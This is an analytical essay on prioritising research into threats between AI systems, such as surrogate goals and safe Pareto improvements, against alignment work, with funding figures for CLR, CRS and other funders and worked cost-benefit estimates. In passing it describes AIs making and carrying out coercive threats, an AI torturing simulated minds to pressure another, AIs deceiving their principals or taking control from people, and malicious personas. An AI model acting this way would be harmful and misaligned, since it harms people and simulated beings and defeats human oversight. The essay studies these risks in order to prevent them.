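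Wei Dai distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and governments readily understand from those they tend to overlook. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while an obvious problem remains unsolved, so solving it may bring deployment forward and leave less time for the overlooked problems. Threats between AIs are probably easy to overlook, so research on them would probably do less to bring deployment forward than more familiar alignment work.

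But research on threats depends more than other alignment research on how opponents react. A method that stops an AI from deceiving its principal can succeed whatever rivals think of it, whereas a surrogate goal fails if Alice does not believe it is real. The difference is one of degree, since tools for inspecting an AI's goals could also help Alice prove that she will carry out her threats.

### What outsiders cannot check

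CLR says that much of its strategic readiness research, which is meant to show when its other projects would do more good than harm, remains unpublished. A donor considering CLR's request for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget could read the proofs about SPIs, but not most of the research on whether promoting them might backfire. CLR's work on whether the theory of SPIs requires simultaneous commitments is also unpublished.

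There can be good reasons to keep research private. Publishing it could help threateners, and CLR also wants to test AI assistants on results they have not seen in training. But CLR's 2025 review does not explain why so much of the strategic readiness work is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a study is dangerous to publish or merely unfinished. They also cannot see which ideas CLR rejected because they might backfire, even though other researchers might be about to try the same ones.

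Unpublished knowledge is also easier to lose. Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, the research director who took over part of the leadership, left in August. CLR hoped to hire one researcher for strategic readiness in 2026 to ensure continuity.

CLR seeks comments on its proposals from contacts at AI companies and from others who work on s-risks. These reviewers may catch mistakes, but many of them already share CLR's view of the problem. CLR could also show its private work to a few sceptics who agree to keep the dangerous details secret, and let them publish their overall judgement.

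## How much effort the work deserves

A donor who thinks research on threats would do more good than harm still has to compare it with other uses of the money. The comparison depends on how likely the problem is to cause a catastrophe if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, how bad the catastrophe would be, how likely today's work is to address the problem in the form it finally takes, and how much a useful result costs. Multiplying the first three and dividing by the fourth gives a rough value for the next unit of effort.

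### A calculation about a different risk

Shah and Dai made a similar comparison in their 2021 discussion, about AI persuasion rather than threats. Dai worried that AI might become so persuasive that people would be locked into mistaken values. When Dai asked how this compared with the risk of failing at alignment, Shah offered figures that he called very fake.

He guessed that alignment was 100 times as likely as persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing about either. He thought alignment work done now was 10 times as likely as persuasion work to address the right problem, but also 10 times as hard to produce. By these estimates, effort on alignment was about 100 × 10 ÷ 10 = 100 times as valuable as effort on persuasion.

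Dai found the first figure extreme and put it between 1 and 5. If misalignment had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, Shah's figure would imply that persuasion had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, which Shah agreed was about right. The other two figures cancel out, so on Dai's estimate alignment work is 1 to 5 times as valuable as work on persuasion.

Before doing the exercise, Shah said that if it favoured persuasion, he would probably distrust the numbers and keep his opinion. His figures therefore reflect that opinion and are not independent evidence for it.

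These estimates are still useful as a template. Shah could leave out how bad the outcomes are because he was comparing two causes of existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks threats resemble persuasion in other respects can add that factor. For work on threats to be as valuable as alignment work, the outcomes it prevents must be 100 times as bad as those alignment work prevents on Shah's figures, or 1 to 5 times as bad on Dai's.

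Threats may differ from persuasion in every term of the estimate. Shah counts a catastrophe against a problem only if solving that problem alone would have prevented it. This already excludes threats that an aligned successor would have defused anyway, so discounting the result again for that reason would count the same objection twice. But Shah's measure misses some of the harm threats can do. Suppose AIs have already taken control from people for good, and one of them tortures simulated minds to put pressure on another. Solving the problem of threats would have prevented the torture, though not the existential catastrophe.

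Some work in this area is more likely than other work to address the right problem. The theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) doesn't depend on AI systems being language models, whereas a prompt that works on GPT-4 may be useless in five years. Shah also pointed out that a solution makes no difference until somebody works out how to implement it and the right people implement it. If finding a solution, working out how to implement it and persuading people to adopt it each have an even chance of success, one project in eight would change anything.

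Cost is hard to estimate too, because a donor can find out what a year of a researcher's time costs but not what a useful result will cost. The first experiment on surrogate goals needed only a small team, but some of the conceptual questions that Baumann raised in 2017 are still open. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can work together, has the same difficulty. It explains in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that the work it supports typically takes years to have a measurable impact and that many of its grants are for unfinished projects.

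### The objection that threats are too speculative

Shah also argued that speculative risks in general should be given low probabilities. A catastrophe from persuasion requires people to use AI to be very persuasive, AI to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, and the damage to be severe enough. Shah thought that if he discussed other dangers as much as this one, he would find 10 to 300 equally plausible ones. He treated these risks as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 1. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of at most 1 in 10 if there are 10 of them, or 1 in 300 if there are 300.

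He expected the true figures to be well below these limits, which would be reached only if a catastrophe were certain. Also, a world in which persuasion went badly wrong would probably be bad at coordinating, so something else might have ruined it anyway. He thought alignment was different because it was more of a direct technical challenge and the case for it was less speculative.

The case for threats has at least as many steps as the case for persuasion. It requires that there are several powerful agents, one of them makes a binding threat, another cares about the threatened harm, the target refuses, and no remedy has made the result harmless. If each of the five conditions has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 0.03%. Both sets of guesses sound reasonable, but the results differ by a factor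 of about a hundred, the same gap as between Shah's first figure and the low end of Dai's range.

Shah's limit is looser than it looks, because a catastrophe can have two necessary causes. If a war requires both a spiteful AI and a rival with no peaceful fallback, solving either problem would prevent it, so the war counts towards the risk from each. The limit also depends on how people group the risks. Threats could be one item on a long list that includes persuasion, or part of a single large item called bargaining failure.

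More importantly, the argument limits only how likely threats are to cause a catastrophe. If misalignment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and threats have at most a 1 in 300 chance, misalignment is at least 30 times as likely to cause one. Someone who thinks carried-out threats would be 1,000 times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe can accept this and still fund work on threats first.

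This reply makes many people uneasy, because it can justify spending money to prevent almost any outcome, however unlikely, if that outcome is rated bad enough. Philosophers call such reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) warns that there is a fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascalian reasoning.

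The objection is a good reason to give low estimates for likelihood and for the chance that the work addresses the right problem. Those estimates then already account for the objection, so it should not also count as a separate reason to reject the work. The objection is also weaker against small, early studies that could show whether the worry is realistic than against a large programme that assumes it is.

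### How ethics changes the calculation

Ethical views matter mainly because they affect how bad a carried-out threat would be. If s is again the share of resources used to carry out threats, and k is the harm done by each of those units of resources relative to the good it could have done, then threats cause a loss of s × (1 + k), where losing the whole future counts as 1.

On a symmetric view, suffering counts as much as equally intense happiness. If suffering is also no easier to produce than happiness, k is 1, and the loss is at most 2 even if threats use up all resources. Threats would then have to consume half of all resources to break even with alignment at the low end of Dai's range. If alignment's advantage is more than 2 before counting badness, threats can never break even.

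The table shows how large k must be for work on threats to be worth as much as alignment work that prevents the loss of the whole future.

| Alignment's advantage before counting badness | k needed if threats use 10% of resources | k needed if threats use 1% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dai's low figure) | 9 | 99 |
| 5 (Dai's high figure) | 49 | 499 |
| 100 (Shah's figure) | 999 | 9,999 |

If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, k is 10, which is enough only for the smallest figure in the table. One advocate of work on s-risks would accept a second of extreme suffering only in return for ten years of extreme bliss, which makes k about 300 million, far more than any figure in the table. But the advocate also says this ratio varies greatly between imagined scenarios, so it is a weak basis for dividing a budget.

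People with symmetric views may also have reason to choose a k above 1. Many think a very good life needs freedom, variety and contact with reality. A very bad life needs none of these, so it may take fewer resources to create.

On the most extreme suffering-focused views, only suffering matters, so human extinction is not bad in itself and alignment work is valuable only if it reduces suffering. But most suffering-focused views allow that other things matter too, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). The Center itself believes that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, but it is also committed to a plurality of values and to cooperation.

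A donor who is unsure about ethics could average k across the views. With a 90% chance that k is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, the average is about 101, almost all of which comes from the less likely view. The donor could instead split the budget between the views in proportion to their probabilities, so that 10% of the money went to the work that is best on the suffering-focused view. This prevents one extreme value of k from determining the whole budget, but still funds some work on the worst outcomes.

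One can also argue from responsibility, without giving suffering special weight. People who plan to have many children ought to take reasonable precautions against any of them having a miserable life. Similarly, people who want a future with vast numbers of new beings may owe those beings reasonable precautions against s-risks.

### Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks

Baumann divides the case for focusing on s-risks into three beliefs: that people should try to improve the long-term future, that preventing severe suffering should take priority, and that the best way to do this is to prevent the worst outcomes. He treats each as a matter of degree.

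The argument for the first belief is that future beings matter as much as present ones and will probably far outnumber them. But nobody can predict the effects of today's actions very far ahead, and later generations may undo what people do now or be better placed to solve the problems. The future will also depend on the decisions of a vast number of people, so each person's influence could be small enough to offset the enormous stakes. Baumann thinks people alive today may be unusually influential, because they can affect later generations, who can't affect them in return.

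The second belief depends on facts as well as ethics. A donor deciding whether to focus on suffering should compare how much suffering the next dollar could prevent with how much good it could otherwise do. This is a different question from how much suffering the future will contain. Optimists can point out that technology may make it easier to get what people want without causing suffering, and that few people want to cause harm. Pessimists can point to the rapid growth of factory farming, since people may treat artificial minds the same way.

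To explain the third belief, Baumann imagines a future without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. Preventing the worst future should come first if it is worse than the middle one by enough to outweigh its lower probability. Baumann finds this plausible, but he isn't sure how much of the expected suffering would occur in the worst futures, because much of it might occur in futures that are only moderately bad.

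He also considers biases that could lead people to give s-risks too little or too much weight. People may dismiss s-risks because they are depressing to think about. They also tend to prefer eliminating a problem that causes 10 units of suffering over reducing a larger one from 100 units to 90, even though both prevent the same amount. But people who work on s-risks may overestimate their influence over the distant future, or treat a series of plausible assumptions as though each were certain.

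Few people work on s-risks, but Baumann argues that how neglected they are also depends on how many people will work on them later. He distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from those that only a minority who care about animals or artificial minds would consider bad. Ruinous threats between AIs would often be bad for the AIs' principals, so powerful people will have selfish reasons to prevent them. That makes threats less neglected than they seem today, although the principals might not care about simulated victims.

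Even Baumann, who helped found an organisation to prevent s-risks, concludes that they deserve only moderate priority, and that further work on them is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. Research on threats also has to share that priority with work on other sources of s-risk. Baumann suggests that some projects, such as improving political systems or reducing the influence of malevolent people, would do good in many scenarios and on many moral views.

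### Who does the work now

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £2.36 million in 2024 and had 17 employees, according to its entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales. Its spending had risen from £1.72 million in 2022, while its income had fallen from £3.38 million to £2.31 million. CLR's *2025 Budget* lists planned expenses of £1.50 million, including about £880,000 for employees. That figure leaves out some money reserved for grants, so CLR didn't necessarily plan to cut its spending by a third.

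The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026 to hire one to three researchers on model personas, one on strategic readiness and a community coordinator, to pay for computing, and to maintain a year's reserves. Its list did not include a new researcher on SPIs. Tristan Cook has been managing director since the leadership changes in 2025. Niels Warncke leads the empirical research, which is mainly on personas, and DiGiovanni leads the work on SPIs.

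Personas also received more attention than SPIs in 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists eight summer research fellows, six of whom worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader strategy. The Center's list of publications for 2026 has nine items about personas and six about SPIs and how to think about bargaining. The publication count is a crude measure, since a short guide counts as much as a paper in *Nature*.

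The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller. It sought $200,000 for 2026 in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. All its money comes from individual donors. It planned to research s-risks and suffering-focused ethics, run an introductory fellowship and promote a book by Vinding, so only part of the $200,000 could support research on threats.

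Much more money is available for cooperation between AI systems in general. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that also funds CLR, has committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, it gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, and its main concerns include conflict, malevolent uses of AI and the welfare of AI systems. In 2021, under an earlier name, it also committed $3 million to a laboratory led by Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page. Several of the main groups in this field have therefore relied on the same funder and could all lose funding if it changed its priorities.

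In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation invited applications to a larger programme, described in its *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The programme offers grants of up to $1 million over one or two years, and Schmidt Sciences is among the funders, according to the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The foundation worries about conflict among groups of AI agents, but also about collusion, instability and new security weaknesses. A researcher studying threats could apply, but would compete with people studying all these subjects.

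Ordinary alignment research receives far more funding. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and has announced its first 60 grants. That is 18 times CLR's planned expenses for 2025, although the Alignment Project may spend the money over several years. The £27 million also excludes other grant programmes and what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

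### What the move to personas implies

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has long regarded conflict as a major cause of s-risks, but it decided to put most of its empirical effort into personas. Its plans for 2025 give reasons other than a loss of confidence in that view. CLR wanted an empirical agenda that outsiders could easily assess, so that it could build expertise, a reputation and relationships with AI companies. It considered three subjects: personas, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and how to get AI assistants to help with research on strategy. It planned to choose based on tractability, its team's skills and opportunities to work with others.

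This choice doesn't show that CLR stopped believing that threats are dangerous. Work on personas also overlaps with work on threats, since an AI with a malicious persona might carry out a threat that an indifferent AI would abandon. In 2026 CLR decided to narrow its work on personas to malevolent ones, which brings it closer to the problem of threats.

But the choice is some evidence about how much effort it takes to get useful results on SPIs. An organisation with unusually strong reasons to study conflict wanted a subject in which it could make visible progress, and it chose something other than SPIs. The choice seems to have worked, since AI companies followed up its work on emergent misalignment. SPIs have not yet attracted comparable interest.

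A subject that helps an organisation build a reputation is likely to be one that other people already value, so an organisation's choice to work on it is weaker evidence about the value of a neglected one. By mid-2026 CLR described its progress on SPIs as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It ran a four-week course on SPIs in August, partly to find people it might hire. If a lack of people limits progress, another researcher could be very useful. A donor who wants to fund one to work on SPIs should ask what a gift to CLR would support, because the money could easily fund work on personas instead.

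### Whether ordinary alignment work already helps

Some alignment researchers believe that if the field cared only about s-risks, it would do much the same work as it does now. One of their arguments is that people who keep control of their AI can decide how to respond to threats and improve their policies as they learn more. Another is that an AI whose goals are almost right may be more dangerous than one whose goals have nothing to do with people, because an AI with a distorted idea of what people care about might create vast numbers of suffering minds.

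One safety researcher compares building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and parts of the board around it are terrible outcomes. A dart that misses the board is an AI that is indifferent to people, which may kill everyone but causes little suffering. The researcher expects developers to hit the board even without special effort, because they all want AI that does roughly what they intend. If so, better aim would reduce the risk of extreme suffering.

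The reply is that an AI that serves humane people gives threateners a target. Alignment work that turns an indifferent AI into an aligned one could therefore increase the risk from threats. It could also turn some complete failures into near misses. One participant in this debate thought it almost as likely as not that most alignment work increases s-risks.

The disagreement depends on how often alignment work prevents near misses rather than indifferent AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a near miss has a 10% chance of leading to an s-risk, an aligned AI has a 2% chance because of threats, and an indifferent AI has none. Moving one percentage point of probability from near misses to aligned AI then reduces the total risk by 0.08 points, while moving one from indifferent AI to aligned AI increases it by 0.02 points. Alignment work therefore reduces s-risks overall if more than a fifth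 of the probability it moves to aligned AI comes from near misses. If it also creates new near misses, that share must be higher.

Nobody knows these figures, but even if alignment research did increase s-risks somewhat, stopping it would not be sensible. AI companies would still try to align their systems, and without good research they might produce more near misses. Work on threats could instead reduce the 2%. It is also likely to affect s-risks more than general alignment work, whose effects may partly cancel out.

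Alignment researchers could do some of this work. Where several ways of aligning an AI seem workable, they could favour the one whose failures are least likely to cause extreme suffering. One contributor to the debate suggested that if alignment researchers took s-risks extremely seriously, they would spend more than 10% of their time studying how alignment methods could fail and cause such suffering. They may be better placed to do this than s-risk specialists because they know more about how advanced AI systems work.

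### Three ways to divide the effort

Each new researcher usually adds less as a field grows, so even a strong argument for working on threats justifies only a limited number of people. Suppose 10 people work on threats and 1,000 on alignment, and that each time the number working on threats doubles, the next researcher adds half as much as before. Suppose also that Shah's and Dai's figures apply to threat research at its present size, and that the value of another alignment researcher stays the same. The table shows how bad a carried-out threat would have to be, as a multiple of an alignment failure, to justify threat research fields of different sizes.

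| Alignment's advantage before counting badness | 10 people | 40 people | 250 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dai's low figure) | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| 5 (Dai's high figure) | 5 | 20 | 125 |
| 100 (Shah's figure) | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |

The first option is to do no specialised work now. This is reasonable if one accepts Shah's figure and a symmetric view of ethics, because the badness is then at most 2, provided that suffering is no easier to produce than happiness. Donors could save their money until the problem becomes clearer, and Baumann regards saving as a particularly robust way to help the long-term future. Alignment researchers could watch for signs that threats are becoming urgent or easier to study.

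Waiting is risky because some useful decisions may have to be made before AI systems start making commitments. Experienced researchers may also move to other jobs, and training others would take time. At Dai's high figure, even a badness of 2 would justify keeping about four people.

The second option is a small specialist effort of perhaps 40 people, about 4% of the combined workforce. At CLR's 2024 spending of about £139,000 per employee, it would cost £5.5 million a year, roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's total funding. For that share of the workforce to be justified on Dai's figures, carried-out threats would have to be between 4 and 20 times as bad as a failure of alignment. Someone who gives moderate extra weight to suffering could accept that if threats might use a tenth or more of all resources. At a tenth, k would have to be between 39 and 199.

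These figures are still demanding, so the case for 40 people is harder to make than the small share of the budget suggests. But the field could grow in steps. A few more researchers could test whether AI agents redirect their threats towards surrogate goals, whether rivals believe those goals are real, and which assumptions about SPIs hold. If most of the results were discouraging, donors could stop before spending much.

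The third option is to give threats a major share of the combined workforce, such as a fifth, or 250 people. For this to be worthwhile, a carried-out threat would have to be 25 to 125 times as bad as an alignment failure on Dai's figures, and 2,500 times as bad on Shah's. A person who gives extreme weight to suffering can accept even the ratio of 2,500. Others would need evidence that threats are much more likely than alignment failures, that research on threats is unusually effective, or that returns fall much more slowly than in this example.

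A major share would also be hard to spend well now. CLR is still looking for people who can work on SPIs, and 240 newcomers would find few experienced researchers to train them. Many would probably move into neighbouring subjects that other funders already support, such as collusion between AI agents. Rapid growth would also make it more likely that someone promotes a remedy before others have checked it for harmful side effects. So even a donor who wants a field of 250 has reason to start by funding a few people who can test the existing ideas and train others.
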